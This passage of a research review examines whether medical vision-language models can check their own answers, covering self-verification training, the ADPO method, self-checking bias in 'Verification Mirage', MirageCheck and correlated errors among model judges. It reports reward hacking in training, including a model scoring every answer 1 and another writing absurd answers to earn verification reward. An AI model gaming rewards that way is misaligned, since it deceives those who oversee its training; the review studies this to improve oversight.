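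The answering reward, r_g, compares the model's answer y to problem x with the reference answer y*. In its simplest form, it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For the verifying reward, r_v, the model receives the problem and one of its own recent answers, y, and returns a verdict v. The reward is 1 if v agrees with c, the label that records whether y was correct. The model never sees the reference answer, which is used only to calculate the rewards.

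Training compares each reward with the others in a group of eight attempts:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage A of 1.73 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less probable. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

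As a single objective, the two tasks would be:

J(θ) = E[ r_g(y, y*) ] + λ E[ r_v(v, c) ]

with y drawn from π_θ(· | x) and v drawn from π_θ(· | x, y). The symbol θ stands for the weights that both tasks share, E for an average over problems and attempts, and λ for the importance of verification. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not add the terms in this way. They train on one at a time, so the number of steps spent on each takes the place of λ. During the verification steps the answers are fixed, and the model cannot earn more by writing answers that are easy to reject.

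One schedule trains the model on verification for 400 steps and then on answering for 600. The other alternates between the two tasks, and each verification phase uses answers from the answering phase just before it. The table gives average answering accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verifying only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
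| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verifying first, then answering | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Surprisingly, models rewarded only for their verdicts (second row) solved about as many problems as models rewarded for their solutions, probably because judging a mathematical answer often means solving the problem again. The 7B model also used only about a quarter as much text per problem after verification training as after answer training.

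Verification training matched answer training in the smallest model, but this is a modest achievement because answer training did little for that model. On the four benchmarks where the paper also gives majority-vote results for the untrained 1.5B model, average accuracy was about 23 percent before training, 23 percent after answer training and 25 percent after verification training. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave useful but not large gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points over answer training alone.

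Learning to answer did not reliably make models better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues had each model judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Untrained | After answer training | After verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Verification training also helped models of all three sizes check another model's answers. But at 7B, answer training helped almost as much, so the evidence that answering does not teach verification comes mainly from the smaller models.

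The researchers' choice of training examples matters for medical use. They balanced right and wrong answers, because a model that is usually right could otherwise earn high rewards by accepting every answer. They also discarded every problem that the model got wrong on all attempts, reasoning that such problems are beyond its ability and teach it little. If a medical generator mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax in all eight attempts, this rule would remove the case from verification training.

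### When one reward undermines the other

In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to write an answer and then, in the same output, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. To develop this method, ADPO, they had to solve two problems that a medical version would probably face too.

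One problem came from a right-or-wrong reward for the score. As the model improved, most of its answers were correct, so a high score usually earned the reward. Within 17 training steps, it was giving nearly every answer a score of 1, right or wrong. Such a model would have a false acceptance rate close to 100 percent if used as a detector.

Qiu and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on ranking. It compares each answer's score only with the scores of answers of the opposite kind in its group, right against wrong. An answer's reward is the share of its comparisons in which the right answer has the higher score. Suppose six of eight answers are right, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. A wrong answer with a score of 0.4 ranks below five of the six, so its reward is 5/6, or 0.83. If every answer has the same score, the reward is zero.

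The other problem arose when they added the two rewards together. The model began to write obviously wrong answers and give them very low scores. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of solving a hard problem, and its scores on such problems are no better than chance. A real attempt earns on average about 0.3 for the answer and 0.5 for the score, or 0.8 in total. If the group contains right answers with higher scores, an absurd answer with a score near 0 earns nothing for the answer but almost 1 for the score, which is more than a real attempt earns.

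ADPO avoids this by calculating the advantages separately and applying each to different parts of the text:

J(θ) = Mᵃ ⊙ J(Aᵃ) + Mᵖ ⊙ J(Aᵖ)

The mask Mᵃ is 1 for the word fragments of the answer and its reasoning and 0 elsewhere, while Mᵖ is 1 only for the fragments of the score. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication fragment by fragment. Both advantages update the same network, but because of the masks, the answer's advantage Aᵃ changes only how the model answers, and the score's advantage Aᵖ changes only how it scores.

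Qiu and colleagues report that AUROC for verification was up to 34.1 percent higher, and that accuracy rose by 2.8 points on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and by 1.4 points on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. They also tested the method on locating objects and operating phone apps, but not on medical images. The ranking reward has the same limitation as the selection rule for the mathematics models. When all the answers in a group are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing about how to score them.

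### Medical models with related training

A Utrecht University thesis shows that training on a second task does not automatically make reports more accurate. In *Multitask Learning for Medical Image Report Generation with Structured Table Integration*, Vasilyev (2025) jointly trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B to write chest X-ray reports and to classify the diseases in each image, hoping that learning to recognise a disease would help the model report it correctly.

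The extra task brought no meaningful improvement. Only 8 percent of the reports were completely accurate, while 29 percent contained major hallucinated findings and 35 percent omitted critical abnormalities. The model learned to classify diseases only weakly, with an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.46, and a better classifier might have helped more. Vasilyev concludes that the architecture is at fault, a broad claim to base on one adapted seven-billion-parameter model.

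Disease classification also differs from error detection, because the model learned to name what an image shows without having to decide whether a written statement was false. The thesis is therefore evidence against assuming that any related task will help, but it doesn't test the kind of training that Chen, Wang and colleagues used.

The endoscopy study by Khanal and colleagues comes closer, because it trained models to flag wrong sentences, though the sentences were written by GPT-4o and not by the models themselves. Its results also weaken the case for a benefit. The clinical expert's average ratings after detection training and after standard fine-tuning differed by only about 4 percent, while the expert's repeated ratings of the same report varied by about 11 percent. When ChatGPT rated how closely reports matched the corrected versions, DeepSeek-VL scored lower after detection training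 (3.63 out of 5) than after standard fine-tuning (3.76).

The standard models were also better at naming the part of the digestive tract. Khanal and colleagues suggested in their reply to the conference's reviewers that detection training may have made the models too cautious, but they had no experiment to confirm it. The fall in object coverage under OSCAR makes the suggestion plausible.

*MedHallTune* trains models to reject errors in the user's question. Each of its 518,000 "hallucination" examples pairs a misleading question with a correct reply. For example, the user asks whether a wall of the heart has ruptured, and the reply is that the image shows no sign of a rupture. Another 509,000 examples contain ordinary questions. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of example and also rated the models' answers for clinical accuracy from 1 to 10. The table shows these ratings.

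| Model | Ordinary questions, before and after | Misleading questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 6.28 → 6.67 | 5.03 → 5.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.12 → 6.17 | 4.28 → 5.29 |
| InternVL-1.5-4B | 6.02 → 6.61 | 4.25 → 5.01 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.95 → 6.56 | 4.21 → 4.68 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 6.03 → 6.49 | 4.82 → 4.97 |

All five models improved on both kinds of question, and LLaVA-Med ended slightly above GPT-5, which scored 5.75 on the misleading ones. But the models could have learned to recognise misleading questions by their wording, without making better use of the image. GPT-4o, which wrote the examples, was instructed to write ordinary questions with "yes" answers where possible, while misleading questions usually call for a "no". Students and physicians checked the test questions for correctness, but this would not remove such a pattern.

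A developer could use this skill to have a model check its own report by turning each claim into a question. The published ratings do not measure how well that would work, because the test questions come from GPT-4o and not from the model's own errors.

### What the studies measured

A generator can hallucinate less, either because it has become more accurate or because it says less, without getting better at detecting the hallucinations that remain.

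| Study | Images | Measured error detection or verification? | Tested on the model's own new answers after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Photographs | Partly, with yes-or-no questions about objects | No, on preset questions |
| *Learning to Self-Verify* | None | Yes | Yes |
| ADPO | Photographs, diagrams and screens | Yes | Yes |
| Vasilyev | Chest X-rays | No, only report quality and disease classification | No |
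| Khanal and colleagues | Endoscopy | No, only the quality of the corrected reports | No |
| *MedHallTune* | Several medical types | No, only the quality of answers | No |

None of the three medical studies reports a false acceptance rate, and no one seems to have published a medical model trained with rewards for both answering and verifying.

The test has to use new answers because training changes the generator, and its old errors may no longer be typical. A developer could start with yes-or-no questions about scans, because a program can calculate both rewards for these without a language model as judge. After alternating training, the model would answer questions about new patients and then judge those answers without the reference. A separate detector, trained on the same examples, would judge them too. The most informative figure would be the false acceptance rate on questions the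 generator gets wrong in every attempt, since a model can have a high average verification score while accepting all of those wrong answers.

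## When the detector repeats the generator's mistakes

A false statement gets past a detector only if the generator writes it and the detector then accepts it. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, and m is the share of those wrong outputs that the detector accepts, then:

Share of outputs with an undetected error = e × m

A detector can accept 20 percent of other models' wrong answers but 60 percent of those from the generator it checks. If 30 of every 100 answers from that generator are wrong, a developer who had measured only the first rate would expect 6 undetected errors per 100 answers, but 18 would occur.

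Anything the generator and detector share tends to raise m. A shared image encoder loses the same details for both, and training on the same reports may lead both to mistake the same shadow for an effusion. When a model checks its own answers, the generator and detector share everything, including their weights.

*MediConfusion* (2024), a benchmark, illustrates how an encoder could cause such errors. Its questions cover pairs of radiology images that look different but are hard to tell apart from the models' internal vectors. Most models did no better than guessing, and they tended to choose the same answer for both images. A detector using the same vectors would have trouble telling which of the two answers was wrong.

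### What MediHallDetector shares with the models it checks

MediHallDetector's CLIP image encoder stayed frozen during training, so the detector kept whatever blind spots CLIP has. It also belongs to the same model family as LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the three generators in its test, and the labelled errors in its training data came from another LLaVA model.

The published test could not reveal whether the detector and generator shared a blind spot, because the detector also received the reference answer. If neither model could detect a small effusion in the image, the detector could still catch the error by comparing the generator's answer with the reference. In a clinic, without a reference answer, it would probably miss the error.

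Comparing the detector's results across generators might still have given a hint. If the 300 test outputs were spread evenly, about 100 came from LLaVA-1.5-13B and 200 from the other two models, InstructBLIP-13B and mPLUG-Owl2. However, *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* gives only combined results for the three.

### How often models accept their own wrong answers

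The most detailed evidence on this problem in medical imaging comes from *Verification Mirage*. Jin and colleagues tested six small open models, three general (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Each model answered questions from five medical datasets. It then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct.

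A language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. It had no access to the images or the verdicts. An expert checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 98.

On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 55 percent, barely above chance. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, and it was the main error for all seven question types. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. The datasets also differ in other ways, so Jin and colleagues do not claim that the medical content caused this difference.

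### Separating own errors from general leniency

A model that accepts most of its own wrong answers may also accept most wrong answers from any other model. To check this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model had written each one. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

In a hypothetical example, verifier A accepts 80 percent of its own wrong answers and 50 percent of model B's. A may be biased towards its own errors, or its errors may be more convincing than B's. If B also accepts 80 percent of A's errors and 50 percent of its own, then A's errors being more convincing is enough to explain the gap. If B accepts only 50 percent of A's errors, that explanation is not enough, and A's extra acceptances must have something to do with A both generating and verifying the answers.

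The statistical model makes this comparison for all six at once. If p is the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, then, leaving out the terms for individual questions and answers:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = V + G + D + S

V represents the verifier's general leniency, G how convincing the generator's errors are, and D the dataset. S is an extra term for each verifier that applies only when the verifier judges its own answer. The odds of acceptance are p / (1 − p), and they are multiplied by exp(S), the odds ratio, when the error is the verifier's own. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance does not depend on whether the error is the verifier's own.

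All six odds ratios were well above 1. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, shows the effect of each ratio on a wrong answer that the verifier would have had a 50 percent chance of accepting from another model.

| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors (95% confidence interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 67% | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
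| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56% | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 92% | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4 | 87% | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma | 77% | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

For example, a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 2.32, which is a chance of about 70 percent (2.32 / 3.32).

The average effect in percentage points is smaller than the last column suggests, because a verifier almost always accepts some wrong answers and almost always rejects others, whichever model wrote them. In a separate test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models accepted their own wrong answers an average of about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio, the gap was 13 points.

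The same test shows that much of this gap is a general preference for the model's own answers. The models also accepted their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but this difference varied between models. The preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers in Gemma-4 and 7 points weaker in Phi-4, though the interval for Phi-4 includes zero. Measured as an odds ratio, the difference was not significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

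It is well established that these models are more likely to accept their own errors, but less clear whether this comes from a bias specific to errors or from a general preference for their own answers. In either case, a hospital's model would accept more of its own mistakes.

### Why looking again rarely helps

One possible cause is that seeing a proposed answer makes the model more likely to agree with it. Jin and colleagues tested this by having the models answer the question again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. Only 125 of 1,503 new answers to questions the models had got wrong (8.3 percent) were right. Hiding the answer removes one source of bias, but the model still answers the same question with the same encoder and knowledge.

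Another possible cause is that the verifiers ignore the image. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. If verdicts depended on the right evidence, the verifiers should often reject right answers after the swap. According to the main text, they still accepted 70.4 percent of the right answers they had accepted before, and 66.4 percent of the wrong ones. The appendix gives 79.6 and 74.3 percent. Changing the image therefore affected verdicts on right and wrong answers almost equally, but this does not prove that the verifiers ignored the image, because some replacements may have shown the same finding.

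Pointing to the relevant part of the image did not reliably help either. On 194 questions and answers from the SLAKE dataset, the researchers either marked the region that human annotators had outlined or cropped the image to it. Marking the region made the models reject more answers, but the additional rejections included about as many right answers as wrong ones. Cropping seemed to do more harm to right answers, although the sample was too small to be sure.

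### When the verdict becomes feedback

Some systems use a model's verdicts to improve its answers. The model answers a question, checks the answer, and then tries again using the verdict and explanation. In such a loop, a false acceptance can do more damage than in a single check, because it can lead the model to keep its mistake.

Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five turns on 6,000 combinations of model and question. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier had approved them. The loop corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers.

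The wording of the prompt template may explain part of the fall in accuracy. On each new attempt, the model is told to give "a corrected answer", apparently even when the verdict was "correct", which could lead it to change a right answer. This would not explain why the verifier accepted so many wrong answers.

### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues also propose a remedy, MirageCheck, which uses the same model without further training. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted, and it has three steps.

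1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then receives the two answers without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It describes what it sees.
3. **Bind.** The model receives this description and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It chooses the answer that the description supports better. If it chooses the new one, MirageCheck withdraws the original acceptance.

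Suppose the first answer places an effusion on the left and the second places it on the right. The neutral question might be "On which side is the lower edge of the lung blurred?" If the model reports that the right side is blurred, this supports the second answer, and the first is no longer approved. The second answer determines what to look for but is not itself treated as evidence against the first.

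MirageCheck accepted 39.5 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 72.9 percent for plain self-checking. It also accepted fewer right answers, about 62 percent compared with about 84 percent. These figures come from the paper's main results table, though the text gives 71.0 percent instead of 72.9. The next table uses the averages from the results table to calculate counts for 1,000 answers, 412 of them right, which matches the models' average accuracy before the feedback loop.

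| | All answers | Accepted by plain self-checking | Accepted by MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 412 | 346 | 255 |
| Wrong | 588 | 429 | 232 |
| Share that is right | 41% | 45% | 52% |

Plain self-checking barely helps the user. It withholds 225 answers, but the share of right answers among the rest rises only from 41 to 45 percent. MirageCheck rejects another 197 wrong answers, but also another 91 right ones. Almost half of the answers it accepts are still wrong.

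The size of MirageCheck's gain over SGV, the best competing method, is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. SGV has the model write down what it sees before it is given the proposed answer. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 19.4 points lower than SGV's in the main table, but 14.6 points lower in the abstract and the per-model table. If the per-model table is right, MirageCheck accepted about 263 of the 588 wrong answers instead of 232.

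Rejecting more answers does not by itself explain the improvement. On the PMC-VQA dataset, changing the same number of acceptances to rejections at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 55.3 percent, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2 percent. Extra computation alone does not explain it either. MirageCheck needs about nine calls to the model per answer, but a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76 percent of wrong answers, compared with 56 percent for MirageCheck, on the cases where every method gave a usable verdict. However, MirageCheck rejected 25 percent of right answers, compared with 11 percent for the vote.

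It is less clear why MirageCheck works so well. Its first step depends on two answers disagreeing, but a model usually repeats its mistake. On PMC-VQA, withdrawing approval whenever the second answer had a different meaning lowered false acceptance only from 72.5 to 64.9 percent, while the full method lowered it to 40.3 percent. Many of the full method's extra rejections must therefore involve cases where both answers had the same meaning, and the description of the method does not explain what the neutral question would distinguish in those cases.

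Results also varied by model and dataset. With MirageCheck, HuatuoGPT-Vision still accepted 67 percent of its wrong answers. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8 percent, slightly below the 52.0 percent for plain self-checking. In the feedback loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3 percent, preventing the decline but not really improving accuracy. It also reduced the share of initially wrong answers that received approval at least once from 87.7 to 42.7 percent, but for MedGemma this share rose on three of the five datasets.

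### Using a different model as the checker

Since models are more likely to accept their own errors, a hospital could have a different model check the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 text models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the table of 1,000 answers, verifier gain is about 3 percentage points for plain self-checking and 11 for MirageCheck.

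Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's errors. Models that solved more problems were not better at checking themselves, because they also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in questions of fact. A person can check a sudoku solution much faster than they can find one, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it. Questions about scans are probably closer to questions of fact, since a verifier has to recognise the same finding as the generator.

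For medical images, a rough estimate suggests that using a different model as the verifier would help but leave most of the problem. If a verifier accepts 71 percent of its own wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for another model's wrong answers is about 18 percentage points lower, it would still accept about 53 percent of them. The 71 percent and 18-point figures come from different samples, so the result is only indicative.

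One reason for the remaining errors is that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

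Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. A vision-language model and a text model from the Llama family agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Two medical generators with different names could have a similar overlap if their developers started from the same language model. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

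Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) linked such similarity to judges' scores in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the reference answer. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Goel and colleagues note that proving similarity caused the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it worse. Both studies used text questions and models that are now more than a year old, but both found that errors became more alike as models improved, so newer models may still have the problem.

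The choice of second model can matter a great deal for a particular finding. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about 432 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of them, MedGemma detected 38 percent and Lingshu 67 percent. Lingshu could therefore catch many of the pneumothoraces that HuatuoGPT-Vision misses, but Qwen2.5-VL would catch none, even though it is also a different model.

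The result for Lingshu also shows that a direct question can help, since its reports in the Seoul emergency study mentioned none of nine confirmed pneumothoraces. But a model that suits one hospital may fail at another. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared MedGemma and CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, on three collections of images. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, MedGemma reported no finding as present in 21,862 judgements. CheXagent missed every positive case for five of the six findings and 89 percent for the sixth, an enlarged heart. Failure this widespread may have a technical cause, such as the image format. CheXagent could have caught a few of the enlarged hearts that MedGemma missed, but for the remaining five findings neither model could have corrected the other's omissions.

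### Asking several models

A panel of models seems safer than a single checker, because all its members would have to make the same mistake. The benefit depends on how independent their errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this for nine models from seven families. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is:

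n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges would count as nine if their errors were independent (φ = 0), and as one if they all made the same errors (φ = 1). On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent judges, n_eff, was therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count as only about 2.6.

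The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong about 51 items, but Kohli calculated that fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Other text studies found the same problem to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

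Some evidence favors panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations to check product labels for online shops. The panel did better than any single judge, even though correlated errors made it equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

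*PSF-Med* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for medical images. It recorded when models changed their answers because a question was reworded, and found that these changes had an average correlation of only 0.07 between models. A second model might therefore catch many errors of this kind. But changed answers indicate instability, and a second model is most needed to catch errors that the first model repeats however the user phrases the question.

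A panel may also be more useful for raising warnings than for choosing answers. In the Colombian study, all 15 models failed on only 1.6 percent of questions, so a hospital could send an answer to a radiologist whenever the models disagreed, instead of trusting the majority. This would produce many warnings. In Kohli's main test, the judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. The *HalluCXR* study also examined an ensemble of six models for chest X-rays.

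### Adding evidence from outside the model

A checker can also receive information that the generator did not have, such as an earlier scan, a laboratory result or the output of a separate image classifier. This could keep it from repeating the generator's errors, since it would no longer depend on the same reading of the same image.

Jin and colleagues tested a simplified version of this idea. They took 40 images on which annotators had drawn a box around a region, and asked whether the centre of the box was left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it. Five models then judged proposed answers, with or without a true fact about the box's position. For a left-or-right question, a fact about the box's horizontal position gives the answer, while a fact about its vertical position is true but irrelevant.

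| Fact supplied | Attempts with a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Position in the other direction | 44% |
| Position in the direction asked about | 57% |

Only the relevant fact helped, and even though it practically contained the answer, the models still gave a correct verdict in only 57 percent of attempts. Excluding replies with no usable verdict raised this to only 60 percent. Outside evidence is useful only if the checker can reason with it, and small models may not do this reliably.

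The experiment also used perfect facts from human annotators. A classifier that supplied the facts in a hospital would make mistakes. If it had learned from the same images and labels as the generator, it might make some of the same mistakes.

### What training could change

The verifiers in *Verification Mirage* received a prompt but no training in error detection. Jin and colleagues chose this restriction to find out what a model can check without outside help. Their results show that shared errors are a serious risk when a medical model checks its own work. They do not show how large the problem is in trained detectors, such as ReXTrust or a model rewarded for correct verdicts, so the 71.0 percent figure should not be applied to those detectors.

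Training is likely to help because the labels come from radiologists' reports or doctors' corrections, which contain information that the generator lacked. Training could also correct a verifier that marks statements as correct too readily, which is a separate fault from missing a finding.

Kale and Bajwa found that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL never reported a pneumothorax, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' hidden states, could detect the condition. The information had passed through the encoder, but the language model failed to use it. This supports the idea that a detector trained on hidden states, such as ReXTrust, could catch errors that the generator makes every time.

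Two models with the same encoder can share a blind spot, but this result suggests that a generator can also fail to report a finding that its encoder captured. However, the probe may have relied on something that often accompanies a pneumothorax, such as a chest drain, which would make the probe less useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

Training could also leave these shared mistakes in place. If developers discard the questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did in mathematics, the model never trains on its most consistent errors. And if they train a detector only on other models' mistakes, it may learn nothing about the mistakes of the generator it will check.

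The cross-generator design could measure this directly. Developers would train one detector from each generator's weights on the same labelled errors, then have every detector judge every generator's new wrong answers without the reference. An odds ratio near 1 for a detector's own generator would mean training had removed the own-error dependence. Repeating the experiment with the encoders unfrozen would show how much of any remaining dependence came from the frozen encoders.

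## Whether a detector works on reports, questions and models it was not trained on

A hospital will rarely use a detector on exactly the kind of output it was trained on. The scanners, patients and report style will differ, and the hospital may replace its generator within a year. Transfer is how well a detector works after such changes, and there are five kinds.

- A detector trained on answers to questions may have to check reports, or the reverse.
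- It may meet a new type of question, such as one about the number of lesions instead of their location.
- The images may come from another hospital, or from another imaging method, such as microscopy instead of X-rays.
- Another generator may have written the text.
- A detector trained on artificial errors will have to find natural ones.

Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a detector that has learned what an effusion looks like may still work when a new generator describes the effusion, but be useless on a microscope slide. The table shows which transfer tests exist for the trained detectors. An empty cell means no result is known, not that the detector failed.

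| Detector | Between reports and answers | New question or error types | New imaging method or hospital | New generators | Artificial to natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediHallDetector (sees the reference answer) | | | | Three, with one combined result | Trained on natural errors |
| Fact-checking model of Mahmood and colleagues | | | | Seven, averages only | Reports from the same seven, averages only |
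| ReXTrust | | | | | Trained on natural errors |
| Llama-3-70B of Sun and colleagues (text only) | | | | | Both radiologists confirmed 99 of 200 warnings |
| Small models of Warr and colleagues (text only) | | Recall 1.5 to 25.9 points lower on unseen severity words | | | Caught 4 of 7 errors |
| GREEN (text only, sees the reference answer) | Right on 93 of 100 answers | | Right on 76 of 100 pathology answers | | |

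No row is complete. The two detectors with the most results on new imaging methods or new wording take only text as input. ReXTrust was tested on 58 patients who were not in its training data, but their X-rays came from the same collection as the training images, and the same generator produced the reports.

### Between questions and reports

MediHallDetector judges both answers and reports, but it was trained on both, so its results cannot show that a skill learned on one carries over to the other.

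It is also unclear how much of the test was new to the detector. The 300 test outputs were responses to items in the Med-HallMark dataset, which also supplied much of the training data. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* describes the training data and the test without mentioning that any images or questions were set aside. The outputs themselves were new, since three other generators wrote them, but the detector may already have been trained on the same scan with the same question and reference answer.

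A random split of the questions could have put versions of the same question about the same image in both the training and test sets. The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword questions without changing their meaning to enlarge the dataset, and they made the confidence-weakening questions by adding one of ten fixed openings. Keeping all of a patient's data in the same set would avoid this overlap.

MediHallDetector also chooses among four labels for reports instead of six. The researchers dropped one label because all the report images are chest X-rays, so they assumed that mistakes about the type of image would not occur. They dropped another because they considered the instructions too clear to induce errors. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time with four labels and 17 percent with six, so a higher accuracy on reports would not mean that the detector was better at checking them.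 The paper breaks down its results by label and not by task, so readers cannot compare the detector's accuracy on the two tasks.

The evidence on GREEN, the model that scores radiology reports against reference reports, comes closer to a real test of transfer. Liao and colleagues used GREEN to evaluate 100 answers that HuatuoGPT-Vision gave to questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset. They checked the evaluations manually and judged 93 of them correct. A checker trained on reports can therefore work on short answers, at least when it has the reference answer. Comparing two texts is probably the part of the job that transfers most easily, because it is much the same for one sentence as for ten.

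### Between question types

Jin and colleagues, who had six models check their own answers, also examined whether some types of question are safer to check than others. They sorted 5,338 questions into seven types: recognising the imaging method, identifying anatomy, classifying disease, judging position, measuring or counting, explaining causes, and listing possible diagnoses. Three language models assigned the types from each question's wording alone, and at least two chose the same type for 91.4 percent of the questions. An annotator with medical training independently labelled 25 questions and chose the same type for 24.

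Across the 210 combinations of six models, five datasets and seven question types, false acceptance rates varied by question type, but the ranges overlapped so much that no type was uniformly reliable or unreliable. False acceptance was also the main error for every type, so a hospital could not make self-checking safe by limiting it to, say, questions about anatomy.

These models had no training in error detection, so the breakdown does not measure how a trained detector transfers. It does suggest that a detector's tendency to reject answers could transfer separately from its ability to tell which answers are wrong. The models accepted too many wrong answers on every type of question, so training on a few types might make them stricter on all of them. The ability to tell which answers are wrong is probably more specific to the type of question, because learning to locate an effusion gives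 little practice in counting lesions.

Results for MirageCheck, the untrained three-step check that Jin and colleagues propose, show how the two can differ. The next table gives the average share of answers accepted on two datasets. The figures for right answers are calculated from the published balanced accuracies and false acceptance rates.

| Dataset | Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
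|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | Plain self-checking | 87% | 73% |
| PMC-VQA | MirageCheck | 67% | 36% |
| MedXpert-QA | Plain self-checking | 80% | 76% |
| MedXpert-QA | MirageCheck | 46% | 42% |

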